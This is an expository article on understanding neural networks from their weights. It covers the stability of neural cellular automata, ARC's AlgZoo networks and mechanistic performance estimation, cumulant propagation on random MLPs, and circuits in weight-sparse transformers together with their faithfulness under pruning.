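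Zuo and colleagues also looked in the rule itself for signs that a pattern would not last. They took each model's state at step 96 and calculated how one application of the rule would stretch or shrink tiny changes to it. In all thirty models at least one kind of change grew, so this calculation did not separate the patterns that lasted from those that didn't. Following small disturbances for 64 steps was more informative. At the average rates for the flower, a disturbance would triple in the seed-only models and shrink to about a fifth of its size in the pool-trained ones. But five models kept their picture even though disturbances grew, and the measurement still requires running the automaton.

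The random mask mattered mainly during training. All ten pool-trained models trained with the mask passed the test at step 96, compared with three of ten trained without it. However, four retrainings without the mask succeeded at lower learning rates. The ten models trained with the mask all kept their pictures for 4,096 steps after the researchers switched it off.

*Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a similar decline in an automaton that sharpens the borders between types of land in maps made from remote-sensing images. It was trained on runs of at most 64 steps, without a pool. The improvement in border accuracy peaked at 2.36 percentage points between about steps 60 and 72, then fell to 0.60 points by step 128.

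Besides training on later states, what a cell receives from its neighbours may also affect how well a model recovers from damage. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) varied this input in *A New Kind of Network?*, using both a pool and damage in training. Models with trained 3×3 filters recovered 59% of the picture quality lost to damage, while models that also had filters reaching four cells away recovered 98%. The second kind had about three times as many parameters, which may explain part of the difference.

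These finite runs suggest that a pool-trained flower will probably still be there at step 10,000, but they don't prove it will last forever.

### The attractor behind the picture

A neural cellular automaton's state can keep changing even when its picture looks still. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) trained three models of a green gecko that differed only in their random starting weights. Training used a pool and damage but no random mask. None of the models settled into a fixed state. One followed a small cycle, and the other two appeared to combine several rhythms in a pattern that never exactly repeats. In those two, the oscillation showed no sign of shrinking over 60,000 steps.

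After slight noise, the state returned to the same oscillation. After large circular cuts, the gecko always regrew, but in the two models whose recoveries Kvalsund and Stovold describe in detail, the full state sometimes settled elsewhere. In the model with the simple cycle, the new position was 0.6 away from the old one, while the cycle is less than 0.02 across. Kvalsund and Stovold suggest that damage can move the automaton to a second attractor with the same visible picture. One can therefore predict the picture after damage without being able to predict the hidden state.

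### Rules made of logic gates

*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues at Google, 2025) replaces the network's weighted sums with logic gates, which should make the rule easier to read. Each gate takes two bits and returns one. There are four possible pairs of input bits, and a gate can return 0 or 1 for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. The wiring stays fixed while training selects the gate at each place.

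Training changes values in small steps, so it uses numbers between 0 and 1 in place of bits and formulas in place of logic gates. AND becomes a·b, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 these give 0.18 and 0.74, and with inputs of exactly 0 or 1 they match the real gates. Each gate starts as a mixture of all 16 two-input operations and becomes the most probable one when training ends. The finished rule is an ordinary digital circuit, and each cell's state is a string of bits.

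Miotti and colleagues first trained a circuit on single steps of the Game of Life, using all 512 possible neighbourhoods, and it learned every one. Those cases cover the whole rule, so the circuit will run Life correctly on a grid of any size for any number of steps. Checking them doesn't require understanding the gates. Of the 3,199 gates, 336 do more than pass an input along. A person can follow the circuit wire by wire, but the paper doesn't explain what the individual gates contribute. Such an explanation is possible for the two units in Gilpin's hand-built network.

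The other circuits were trained to produce a picture after a set number of steps, with no target for the steps in between. For a checkerboard, each cell had 8 bits, and training used a 16×16 grid, 20 steps and random starting states. The learned circuit had 22 active gates, and removing those with no connection to the output left five. The circuit still produced the checkerboard on a grid four times as wide and high, run for 80 steps. It also formed the pattern around a block of disabled cells and filled in the gap once they were switched back on, although training had included neither a pool nor damage.

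By contrast, picture-growing rules trained without a pool usually failed on longer runs. The starting states probably account for much of the difference. Each checkerboard run began from random bits, so training covered many different disordered grids, and a damaged checkerboard is less disordered than most of them. A lizard rule trained only from the seed always starts from the same state. A checkerboard also repeats every few cells, so a cell needs little information about the rest of the grid.

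The circuit has only five gates, so a person can trace every case by hand. Miotti and colleagues show the circuit and observe that the pattern spreads from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the set-up favours that direction. Their evidence that the circuit works on larger grids still comes from running it on one rather than deriving the result from the gates.

More irregular pictures needed larger circuits. The circuit for a lizard on a 20×20 grid used 577 active gates and 128 bits per cell. The same circuit grew the lizard on a 40×40 grid, so it does not depend on the edges of the original grid. Training covered 12 steps, and the published sequence stops at step 13, when the lizard is complete, so it does not show whether the lizard lasts. The researchers also report that training becomes numerically unstable on larger tasks and needs a lot of manual adjustment.

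### What people have found inside

Kvalsund and Stovold write that researchers can't yet fully understand what such a model has learned, and that equations derived from the rules are too complex to analyse. Two studies from 2026 made partial progress, one by examining states and the other by examining weights.

In *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels*, Guichard and Nichele (2026) studied an automaton with about 9,800 parameters that classifies handwritten digits. One of its 16 channels holds the image, ten hold the votes for the ten digits, and five are hidden. In their example of a 4, one hidden channel picks out edges and another picks out line crossings, and both do the same when the digit is half the size.

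Guichard and Nichele then tested whether these features help with other digits. A "teacher" automaton learned only the digits 0 to 5, and its hidden channels became part of the starting state of a "student" with different weights. The student learned all ten digits well from a few examples each. This is good evidence that the hidden channels contain general information about shapes, but it doesn't show how the weights produce that information, and the experiments used only small, simple images. They also claim that each hidden channel has its own specialised role, because the average similarity between channels is close to zero. This is weaker evidence, because positive and negative similarities can cancel out in an average.

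Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, looked for weight changes that predictably alter the grown picture. They left a trained rule as it was and added a rank-one change, a table of numbers made by multiplying one column by one row. For a layer with 128 inputs and 16 outputs, this takes 128 + 16 = 144 numbers instead of 2,048. One such change makes the picture wider or narrower, and another makes it taller or shorter. Increasing or decreasing the change adjusts the size, even beyond the range used in training. The same changes work on other pictures whose rules derive from the same original weights.

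Hartl and colleagues also trained about 25,000 variants of one rule and found directions in weight space that correspond to the picture's size, its visual style and its splitting symmetrically in two. Someone who knows these directions can predict how moving the weights along one of them will change the final picture, without knowing how the cells produce that change. But the researchers had to grow the pictures and compare them to find the directions.

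## A 432-parameter recurrent network: estimates from its weights versus running it

A recurrent neural network reads its input one item at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Its state is a short list of numbers, which it overwrites at each step as an automaton overwrites its row. An automaton, however, receives no new input as it runs.

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center, which develops mathematical methods for AI safety, published them as test cases for researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely. The largest AlgZoo model that the center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while language models have billions.

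### Three networks with the same task

In the AlgZoo family that the center has studied longest, a network reads n numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. For the inputs 3, 5, 1 the right answer is the first position. Write x(t) for the number that arrives at step t, counting from 0, and h(t) for the state, a list of d numbers called neurons:

```
h(0)   = 0
h(t+1) = max(0, R·h(t) + I·x(t))     for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1
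scores = O·h(n)
```

The recurrent weights (R) combine the old values of the neurons, the input weights (I) bring in the new number, and the cut-off at zero acts on each neuron separately. After the last number, the output weights (O) turn the state into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With d neurons and n inputs, R has d² weights, I has d and O has n·d, so a network with 16 neurons and ten inputs has 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 weights.

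| Parameters | Neurons | Inputs | Accuracy on normally distributed numbers | How far the center understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about one error in 13,000 | fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully, with some doubt |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partly |

O has one row per position, so the largest of these networks can output only ten different positions, but R can be applied to an input of any length. Claims about longer inputs are therefore about the state, not the final answer.

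With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The Alignment Research Center gives a set of weights that solves this case perfectly:

```
R = −1   1      I =  1      O =  1  −1
     1  −1          −1          −1   1
```

After the first number, the neurons contain max(0, x(0)) and max(0, −x(0)), and the first minus the second is x(0). After the second number, they contain max(0, x(1) − x(0)) and max(0, x(0) − x(1)). The scores are then x(1) − x(0) for the first position and x(0) − x(1) for the second, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score. For the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2.

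The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. Each cut-off switches between two straight lines, so the difference between the scores has the form p·x(0) − q·x(1), with different positive values of p and q in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the answer is always right only if p and q are equal, but they agree only to about one part in 2,048. The errors therefore lie in two thin wedges, which together cover about one in 2π · 2,048 ≈ 13,000 directions. This estimate is very close to the error rate the researchers measured by running the network. It took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

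Much the same analysis worked for the 32-parameter network, using approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. It also led to a better network, built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%. But this approach doesn't extend to the 432-parameter network. Each of its 16 neurons can be zero or positive at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. Even if most of them never occur, too many would remain to check one by one.

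### A running maximum in two neurons

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 have weights close to 1, −1 or 0, and the other neurons hardly affect them. Call their values a and b. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, their update is:

```
a(t+1) = max(0, a(t) + b(t))
b(t+1) = max(0, x(t) − a(t) − b(t))
```

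On the inputs 3, 5, 1 this gives:

| Input | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 contains the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest input exceeded it. Their sum is the largest number so far.

To see that this works at every length, write s for a + b. Neither neuron can be negative, so s can't be either, and the first line of the update becomes a(t+1) = s(t). Adding the second line gives

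```
s(t+1) = s(t) + max(0, x(t) − s(t)) = max(s(t), x(t))
```

The sum s(t) starts at 0. If s(t) is the largest of 0 and the first t inputs, then s(t+1) is the largest of 0 and the first t + 1 inputs. By induction, this gives a prediction for inputs of every length from the weights alone, without running the network. The 0 matters only if all inputs so far are negative, which happens to one in 1,024 sequences of ten normally distributed numbers.

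Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 contains the running maximum minus the latest input. Neuron 6 contains the same quantity with the second-latest input left out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. After the inputs 3, 5, 1, neuron 7 contains 5 − 1 = 4 and neuron 6 contains 3 − 1 = 2. Leaving out the 5 lowered the maximum, so 5 is the largest input, and the maximum without it, 3, is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to design a 22-neuron network that computes all ten such maxima and is 99% accurate.

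That doesn't explain the trained network, which has 16 neurons. The Alignment Research Center has not matched most of them to neurons in the hand-built design. A person can describe five, but most of the other eleven have dense connections that are hard to interpret this way. Someone who can describe the five may still be unable to explain from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3% and not 80%.

Martin Keane, a reader of AlgZoo, has since tried to explain more of the network by changing its inputs and switching off individual neurons. When he set all but the two largest inputs to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the smaller numbers interfere and cause the network's errors. Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. He also found that the network seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.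 These findings narrow what an explanation has to cover, but they come from running the network. Keane wrote that his account of the circuit still involved "a fair amount of hand waving".

### Rounded weights and long inputs

The proof about neurons 2 and 4 holds exactly for the whole-number weights. The trained weights are only close to these, and how much the difference matters depends on the length of the input.

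In a hypothetical example, a neuron is supposed to store a value by multiplying it by 1 at each step, but its actual weight is 0.99. After 10 steps it has 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the value left. After 100 steps it has 37%, and after 1,000 steps about 0.004%. A weight of 1.01 would instead multiply the value by about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. An explanation that rounds either weight to 1 would therefore be nearly right over 10 inputs but useless over 1,000.

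In the running maximum, a weight of 0.99 in the first line would shrink an old maximum by 1% per step. A 5 would fall below 4 after 23 steps, so a 4 that arrived later would register as a new maximum. This would not show up in a test with ten inputs unless two of the largest numbers were close together.

The error in this example comes from rounding, since the weights are available in full. Anyone who kept the 0.99 could predict the fading exactly. But rounding made the two neurons understandable, and an explanation that includes every decimal of all 432 weights is hardly shorter than the network. It would be better to keep the simple description and add a bound on how far the real network can drift from it. The researchers say they haven't dealt with the approximation error, and that it matters more in the more complex neurons. Neuron 1, for example, adds and subtracts the values of four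 others, so their errors feed into it.

Errors don't build up in every repeated process. In the automata that Zuo and colleagues trained with a pool, small disturbances to the flower shrank on average. The running maximum is more vulnerable to errors because it has to preserve any value it receives, whether 4.9 or 5. Pulling nearby values back to a fixed one would correct errors but also erase the difference between 4.9 and 5.

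### Two tests of understanding

The Alignment Research Center proposes that an explanation of a trained network should yield a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from its weights. With ten positions to choose from, a crude estimate is 10% accuracy, which requires no analysis. The center has two ways to judge whether an estimate improves on that.

One way to judge an estimate made from the weights is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat. One run of the 432-parameter network takes 2,880 multiplications, and 10,000 runs, which a laptop can do almost instantly, are enough to find its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate could also be close by luck, so the center adds enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averages the squared error over many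 noisy versions. The estimate for the ten-parameter network easily beats sampling on this test, and the one for the 32-parameter network roughly matches it. The center has set the 432-parameter network as an open challenge and says it would consider matching sampling on that network a major research breakthrough.

The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much luck an explanation leaves in place. A check whose result had a chance of one in 2ᵏ adds k bits of surprise, and so does anything about the network's accuracy that the explanation still fails to predict. For the ten-parameter network the count is:

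- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in R is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which of p and q is larger in four of the regions;
- about 22 bits for the near-equality of p and q in the other two, at 11 bits each.

The accuracy then follows almost exactly, so the total is about 40 bits. The center considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that lists 10⁴⁸ cases would fail this test badly, even if every case were correct. But nobody has measured how much selection training applied. The center says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" it, and the size of the weights file gives just an upper limit.

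Both tests use an average over a stated set of inputs, here sequences of ten normally distributed numbers. A network could pass both at that length and still behave unexpectedly on sequences of length 1,000. The proof about neurons 2 and 4 covers every length, but it does not establish anything about accuracy.

### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture behind this programme is that reading the weights should never have to be worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states it as the matching sampling principle. For any type of network there should be an estimation algorithm, and for any weights a short explanation to feed into it, such that for every number of samples N:

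```
computing time      ≤ constant · N · (time for one run)
mean squared error  ≤ (variance of the output) / N
```

The right-hand sides describe random sampling with N runs. The explanation may be about as large as the weights, and it needn't make sense to a person, because only the algorithm has to use it. The full version scores the algorithm on its average error over questions chosen at random from a large family, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

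The algorithm also has to be mechanistic, a term the center does not formally define. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose the algorithm has reason to expect an average output of 0, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation contained a structural reason for the other inputs to give 1.

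Estimating from the weights is often a handicap for ordinary averages, but it could help with rare events. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who has found this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the three estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see the event once.

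Structure can also make a naive calculation wrong. If each x is a fair coin flip, the formula (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true with probability 1/8, because all three variables must be true. Multiplying the probabilities of the two brackets, 1/4 each, gives 1/16, because it treats them as independent even though both contain x₂. Shared weights introduce the same kind of repetition.

The principle is still a conjecture. The argument for it is that if a result differs from a naive estimate by too much to be chance, there must be a reason that someone could write down. Even if that is true, finding the reason might take far more work than sampling. The center therefore has a second version, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training and uses a comparable amount of compute to training.

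### Random networks without sampling

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of layers that each multiply a list of numbers by a weight matrix and then apply a cut-off. Each layer has its own random weights. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

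We can calculate a single neuron's average output from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running it. Suppose the neuron outputs max(0, z), where z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then z is normal with mean 0, variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. By a standard formula, the mean of max(0, z) is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from averaging 10,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.03.

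The next layer is harder to calculate because max(0, z) is no longer normally distributed and different neurons are correlated. Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, tracks both effects with summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. The method starts with the known cumulants of the input and works through the network layer by layer. It calculates exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes them. It approximates the cut-off, max(0, z), by a polynomial and discards cumulants above a chosen order K.

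Width makes this work. In a wide random network each neuron sums many small contributions, so its value is close to normally distributed and the higher cumulants are small. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and small enough target errors, their best method needs less time than sampling by a factor of the width n:

```
sampling:             time of order n² / (squared error)
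cumulant propagation: time of order n  / (squared error)
```

The proof covers polynomial activation functions and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't establish how the method performs at any particular width. In tests on networks with a width of 256, four hidden layers and ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero, the method was more accurate than sampling at compute levels spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling because it isn't optimised for real hardware, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

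The advantage is greater for rare outputs. In another test, the researchers replaced the last cut-off with a function that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their estimates had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event, so the sampling estimate would be zero.

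### Depth, and the same weights at every step

The method gets worse as layers are added. At width 256 its best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers they began to lose once they tracked cumulants up to order four. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

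```
constant · (L / n)ᴷ
```

where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. For four layers of width 256, L/n is about 0.016, and tracking more cumulants reduces the error quickly. If L/n is above 1, raising K makes the bound worse.

A recurrent network gets deeper as its input gets longer, because writing out its steps in sequence gives one layer per input number. On ten numbers, the 432-parameter network has ten layers of width 16, so L/n, the depth divided by the width, is 0.625. On 1,000 numbers it would be 62.5. The formula assumes independent random weights in each layer, so it doesn't strictly apply to recurrent networks, but it gives an idea of how far they are from the conditions where the method works.

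Shared weights add another difficulty. If two independent random weights each average zero, so does their product, and such contributions tend to cancel. A weight multiplied by itself is never negative, so contributions can add up when the same matrix is used repeatedly. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary ones "because of the weight sharing", and notes that recurrent networks can in principle perform any computation. A solution for random recurrent networks might therefore be a large step towards the general principle, but the Center has not published one.

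The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that its methods "break down as the depth grows". It is inviting better ones through a public contest on networks with random weights, and entries may read the weights or run the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and the second uses 16 layers of width 1,024 and accepts entries until 17 October 2026. The second phase is easier in one respect, because its ratio of depth to width is the same as in the successful four-layer test. One entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes mixing three parts weight-based estimate with one part sampling, which gave an error score about 25% below its baseline on 100 public test networks. If this result holds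 in the final evaluation, it would suggest that the two approaches make different mistakes and that the best practical method may combine them.

### From random weights to trained ones

Training breaks the assumption that high-order cumulants are small, because it can make one particular combination of many neurons important. A method that keeps only low-order cumulants will miss that combination. Wu and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees apply only to random weights and the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

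The Alignment Research Center reports partial progress on networks with an extremely wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which has been trained. An explanation supplies the important high-order terms, and the algorithm has to add up their effects. The researchers had not solved the problem of adding them up in general. A complete solution would still not cover networks with trained recurrent weights, such as those in AlgZoo.

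The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the plan for finding structure in trained weights as half-baked and says the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in any reasonable time beyond what running it would show. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no practical method of reading them would reveal more than running the network. The center therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Ordinary training doesn't scramble weights on purpose, so reading them afterwards may still work in many cases. But under this plan, a worst-case guarantee requires a record of training, which someone who has only downloaded the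 weights would not have.

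## A bracket-counting circuit and its predicted failure on long lists

Researchers can also change training to make the weights easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). One of these models averages over the context to decide how to close a list in Python code. The researchers correctly predicted from this that the model would get long lists wrong.

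### Training with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero. A neuron receives input from every number in a position's vector and often responds to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have few enough connections for a person to follow. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Most of the models had eight layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context window of 256 tokens.

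The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. For each task they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task. A node is a single neuron, a single number in an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of a position's vector. Pruning freezes the removed nodes at their average values on training text. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86% every time.

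Circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predict text equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model, it performed much worse on the task, so the circuits do contain nodes that the model needs.

Their simplest circuit closes a string with the same type of quote that opened it, as Python requires. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The whole circuit has nine connections. People who inspected recurrent networks by hand had already found some neurons that follow quotes and brackets in 2015 and 2016, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding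 AI from the Inside*. Sparse training adds a short list of the weights that connect such neurons to the output.

### Counting by averaging

In the bracket task, the model sees an unfinished list and has to choose between one closing bracket and two, which are different tokens. The flat list `[a, b, c` needs one, and the nested list `[ [a, b], [c, d` needs two. According to Gao and colleagues, the model does this in three steps:

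1. Detect. The vector for an open bracket has nonzero values in three places that mark it as a bracket. An attention head in layer 2 adds them up, so its value is high at open brackets.
2. Average. The queries of this head are almost zero and its keys are constant, so every position gets the same score. Softmax then gives each of n positions a weight of 1/n, and the output is the plain average of the values. The head writes this average to one number in the position's vector, channel 1249.
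3. Apply a threshold. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. If it is high enough, the head produces a signal for two closing brackets, and otherwise it produces almost nothing.

The third step depends on an attention sink, a fixed extra term in the softmax sum that absorbs attention without contributing a value. Suppose the sink counts as a score of 5 and only one other position matters. If that position has a score of 0, it gets 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, of the attention. If it has a score of 10, it gets 99.3%. A gradual change in the query therefore becomes nearly a yes-or-no decision.

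To see what the average can and can't measure, let the detector be 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets then give 2/10 = 0.2 in a context of 10 tokens and 2/100 = 0.02 in a context of 100. With a made-up threshold of 0.15, the circuit behaves like this:

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | one bracket | yes |
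| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | two brackets | yes |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | one bracket | no |
| Very long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | one bracket | no |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | two brackets | no |

The average measures the density of open brackets in the context, so it is a good guide to nesting only if all contexts are about equally long. No threshold can classify both the nested list of 20 tokens and the flat list of 10 correctly, because they give the same average.

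### Two predicted errors

Gao and colleagues derived two predictions from the circuit. The first was that unmatched open brackets earlier in the text should make the model treat a flat list as nested. When they put such brackets in a code comment, which has no effect on the program, the model closed a flat list with two brackets.

The second prediction was that a long enough nested list should look flat to the model, an effect called context dilution. As predicted, the unpruned model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors followed the value in channel 1249, which fell as the list grew. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

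The circuit predicts which wrong token the model will output on long lists and which internal number will change along with the error. For stray brackets, it predicts the opposite mistake. One might expect a small model to have trouble with long inputs anyway, but that general expectation would not have produced these details.

The transfer to dense models is weaker evidence. It shows that the failure isn't limited to models with few weights, but dense models might fail for a different reason, and the researchers did not trace a bracket circuit in one.

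If the three steps are accurate, the second prediction applies to lists of every length. If the number of open brackets stays fixed as the list grows, the average eventually falls below any positive threshold and stays there. This dilution is an example of a more general limit on attention. However, the description might omit another part of the model that takes over on longer lists. Most of the models had context windows of 256 tokens, so the tests could rule this out only for moderately long lists.

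### What the bracket circuit leaves out

The three steps simplify the circuit found by pruning. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249 and seems to amplify what layer 2 wrote, so the researchers removed layer 3 from the description and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. When they checked this on ordinary code, deleting layer 3's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised it by only 0.0007. Layer 3's contribution is therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant with layer 2's.

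The description also covers little of what the same components do on other text. The simplified circuit has four connections, but its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the description omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task, so someone who had only the weights and didn't know that the model could close brackets would probably not have found it. Even with examples, each of the three circuits the team studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen those three because they looked simple.

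Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form blocks. The researchers have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

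### Pruned circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit that does the task may not be faithful to the unpruned model, because pruning changes the network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication of the sparse-training work as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and task loss. The replication, from February 2026, used short English stories instead of Python. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that these circuits look understandable, then tested whether they describe what the unpruned model does.

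One test compared a normal task with a nonsense one. The normal task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo went home," with "he" or "she" according to the name. In the nonsense task, the right answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A good model of English wouldn't continue the sentence this way, but pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the normal task. Pruning can therefore assemble a behaviour from parts of a network that doesn't have that behaviour.

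Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In all the examples used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right in 81% of such cases, so it must mostly use the first method. The replication repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 circuits used the second method and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, so predictions of the model's behaviour based on one of them would have been badly wrong for such sentences.

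Pruning can also change a node's role. In one pruned circuit, a node's value at the last word showed whether the first person was female, but in the original model that value did not depend on the first person. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over all words. The circuit still worked because it had kept only values that are strong at names and weak everywhere else.

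Part of the explanation is that transformers rescale their vectors between layers. Pruning removes most contributions to a vector, so rescaling enlarges the few that remain, and a node that had little effect before can determine the answer. When the replication kept the original model's scaling, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

These results weaken claims that rest on pruning alone, such as the 16-fold difference in circuit size. A circuit may be small because it uses a method the full model doesn't. The results do not refute sparse training itself. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even freezing nodes at their averages is a lenient test. They found it much harder to pass a stricter test that replaces the value of each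 supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts.

The criticism applies less to the long-list prediction because the researchers tested it on the unpruned model. An unfaithful circuit could still have led to a correct prediction by luck, but that is less likely when channel 1249 in the full model changes along with the error. The researchers don't specify whether the model was pruned for the comment with stray brackets.

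### Splitting dense weights into simple pieces

The models people use are dense, and it is unclear whether anyone can read their weights too. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra layers that translate between their internal vectors. They changed the number that encodes the type of quote in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to choose a single quote where a double quote was correct. The effect was weaker in a second task.

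Researchers at the company Goodfire work on the dense weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each a column u times a row vᵀ:

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + a small remainder
```

A piece of this kind measures how far the incoming vector points in the direction v, then outputs u multiplied by that amount. If v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and the input is (3, 5), the measurement is 3 and the output is (0, 6). Decomposing the 24 matrices yielded about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs 205 on average at each token.

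There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and most have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the pieces so that few are needed at any token and the rest can be removed in any combination. The combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other. If piece A adds 5 to a token's score and piece B subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all unneeded pieces together would count A and B as irrelevant, even though removing only A lowers the score by 5. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations of removals, including partial ones, that do the most damage. The pieces must then be adjusted so that these removals do little damage, or be counted as needed.

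The difference is large in practice. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning keeps six pieces, which on their own raise this to 0.895. If an adversary chooses which of the other pieces to leave in, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six pieces are an incomplete explanation because they can produce "her" but can't suppress the parts of the network that raise the probability of other words. Pruning against an adversary keeps 150 pieces.

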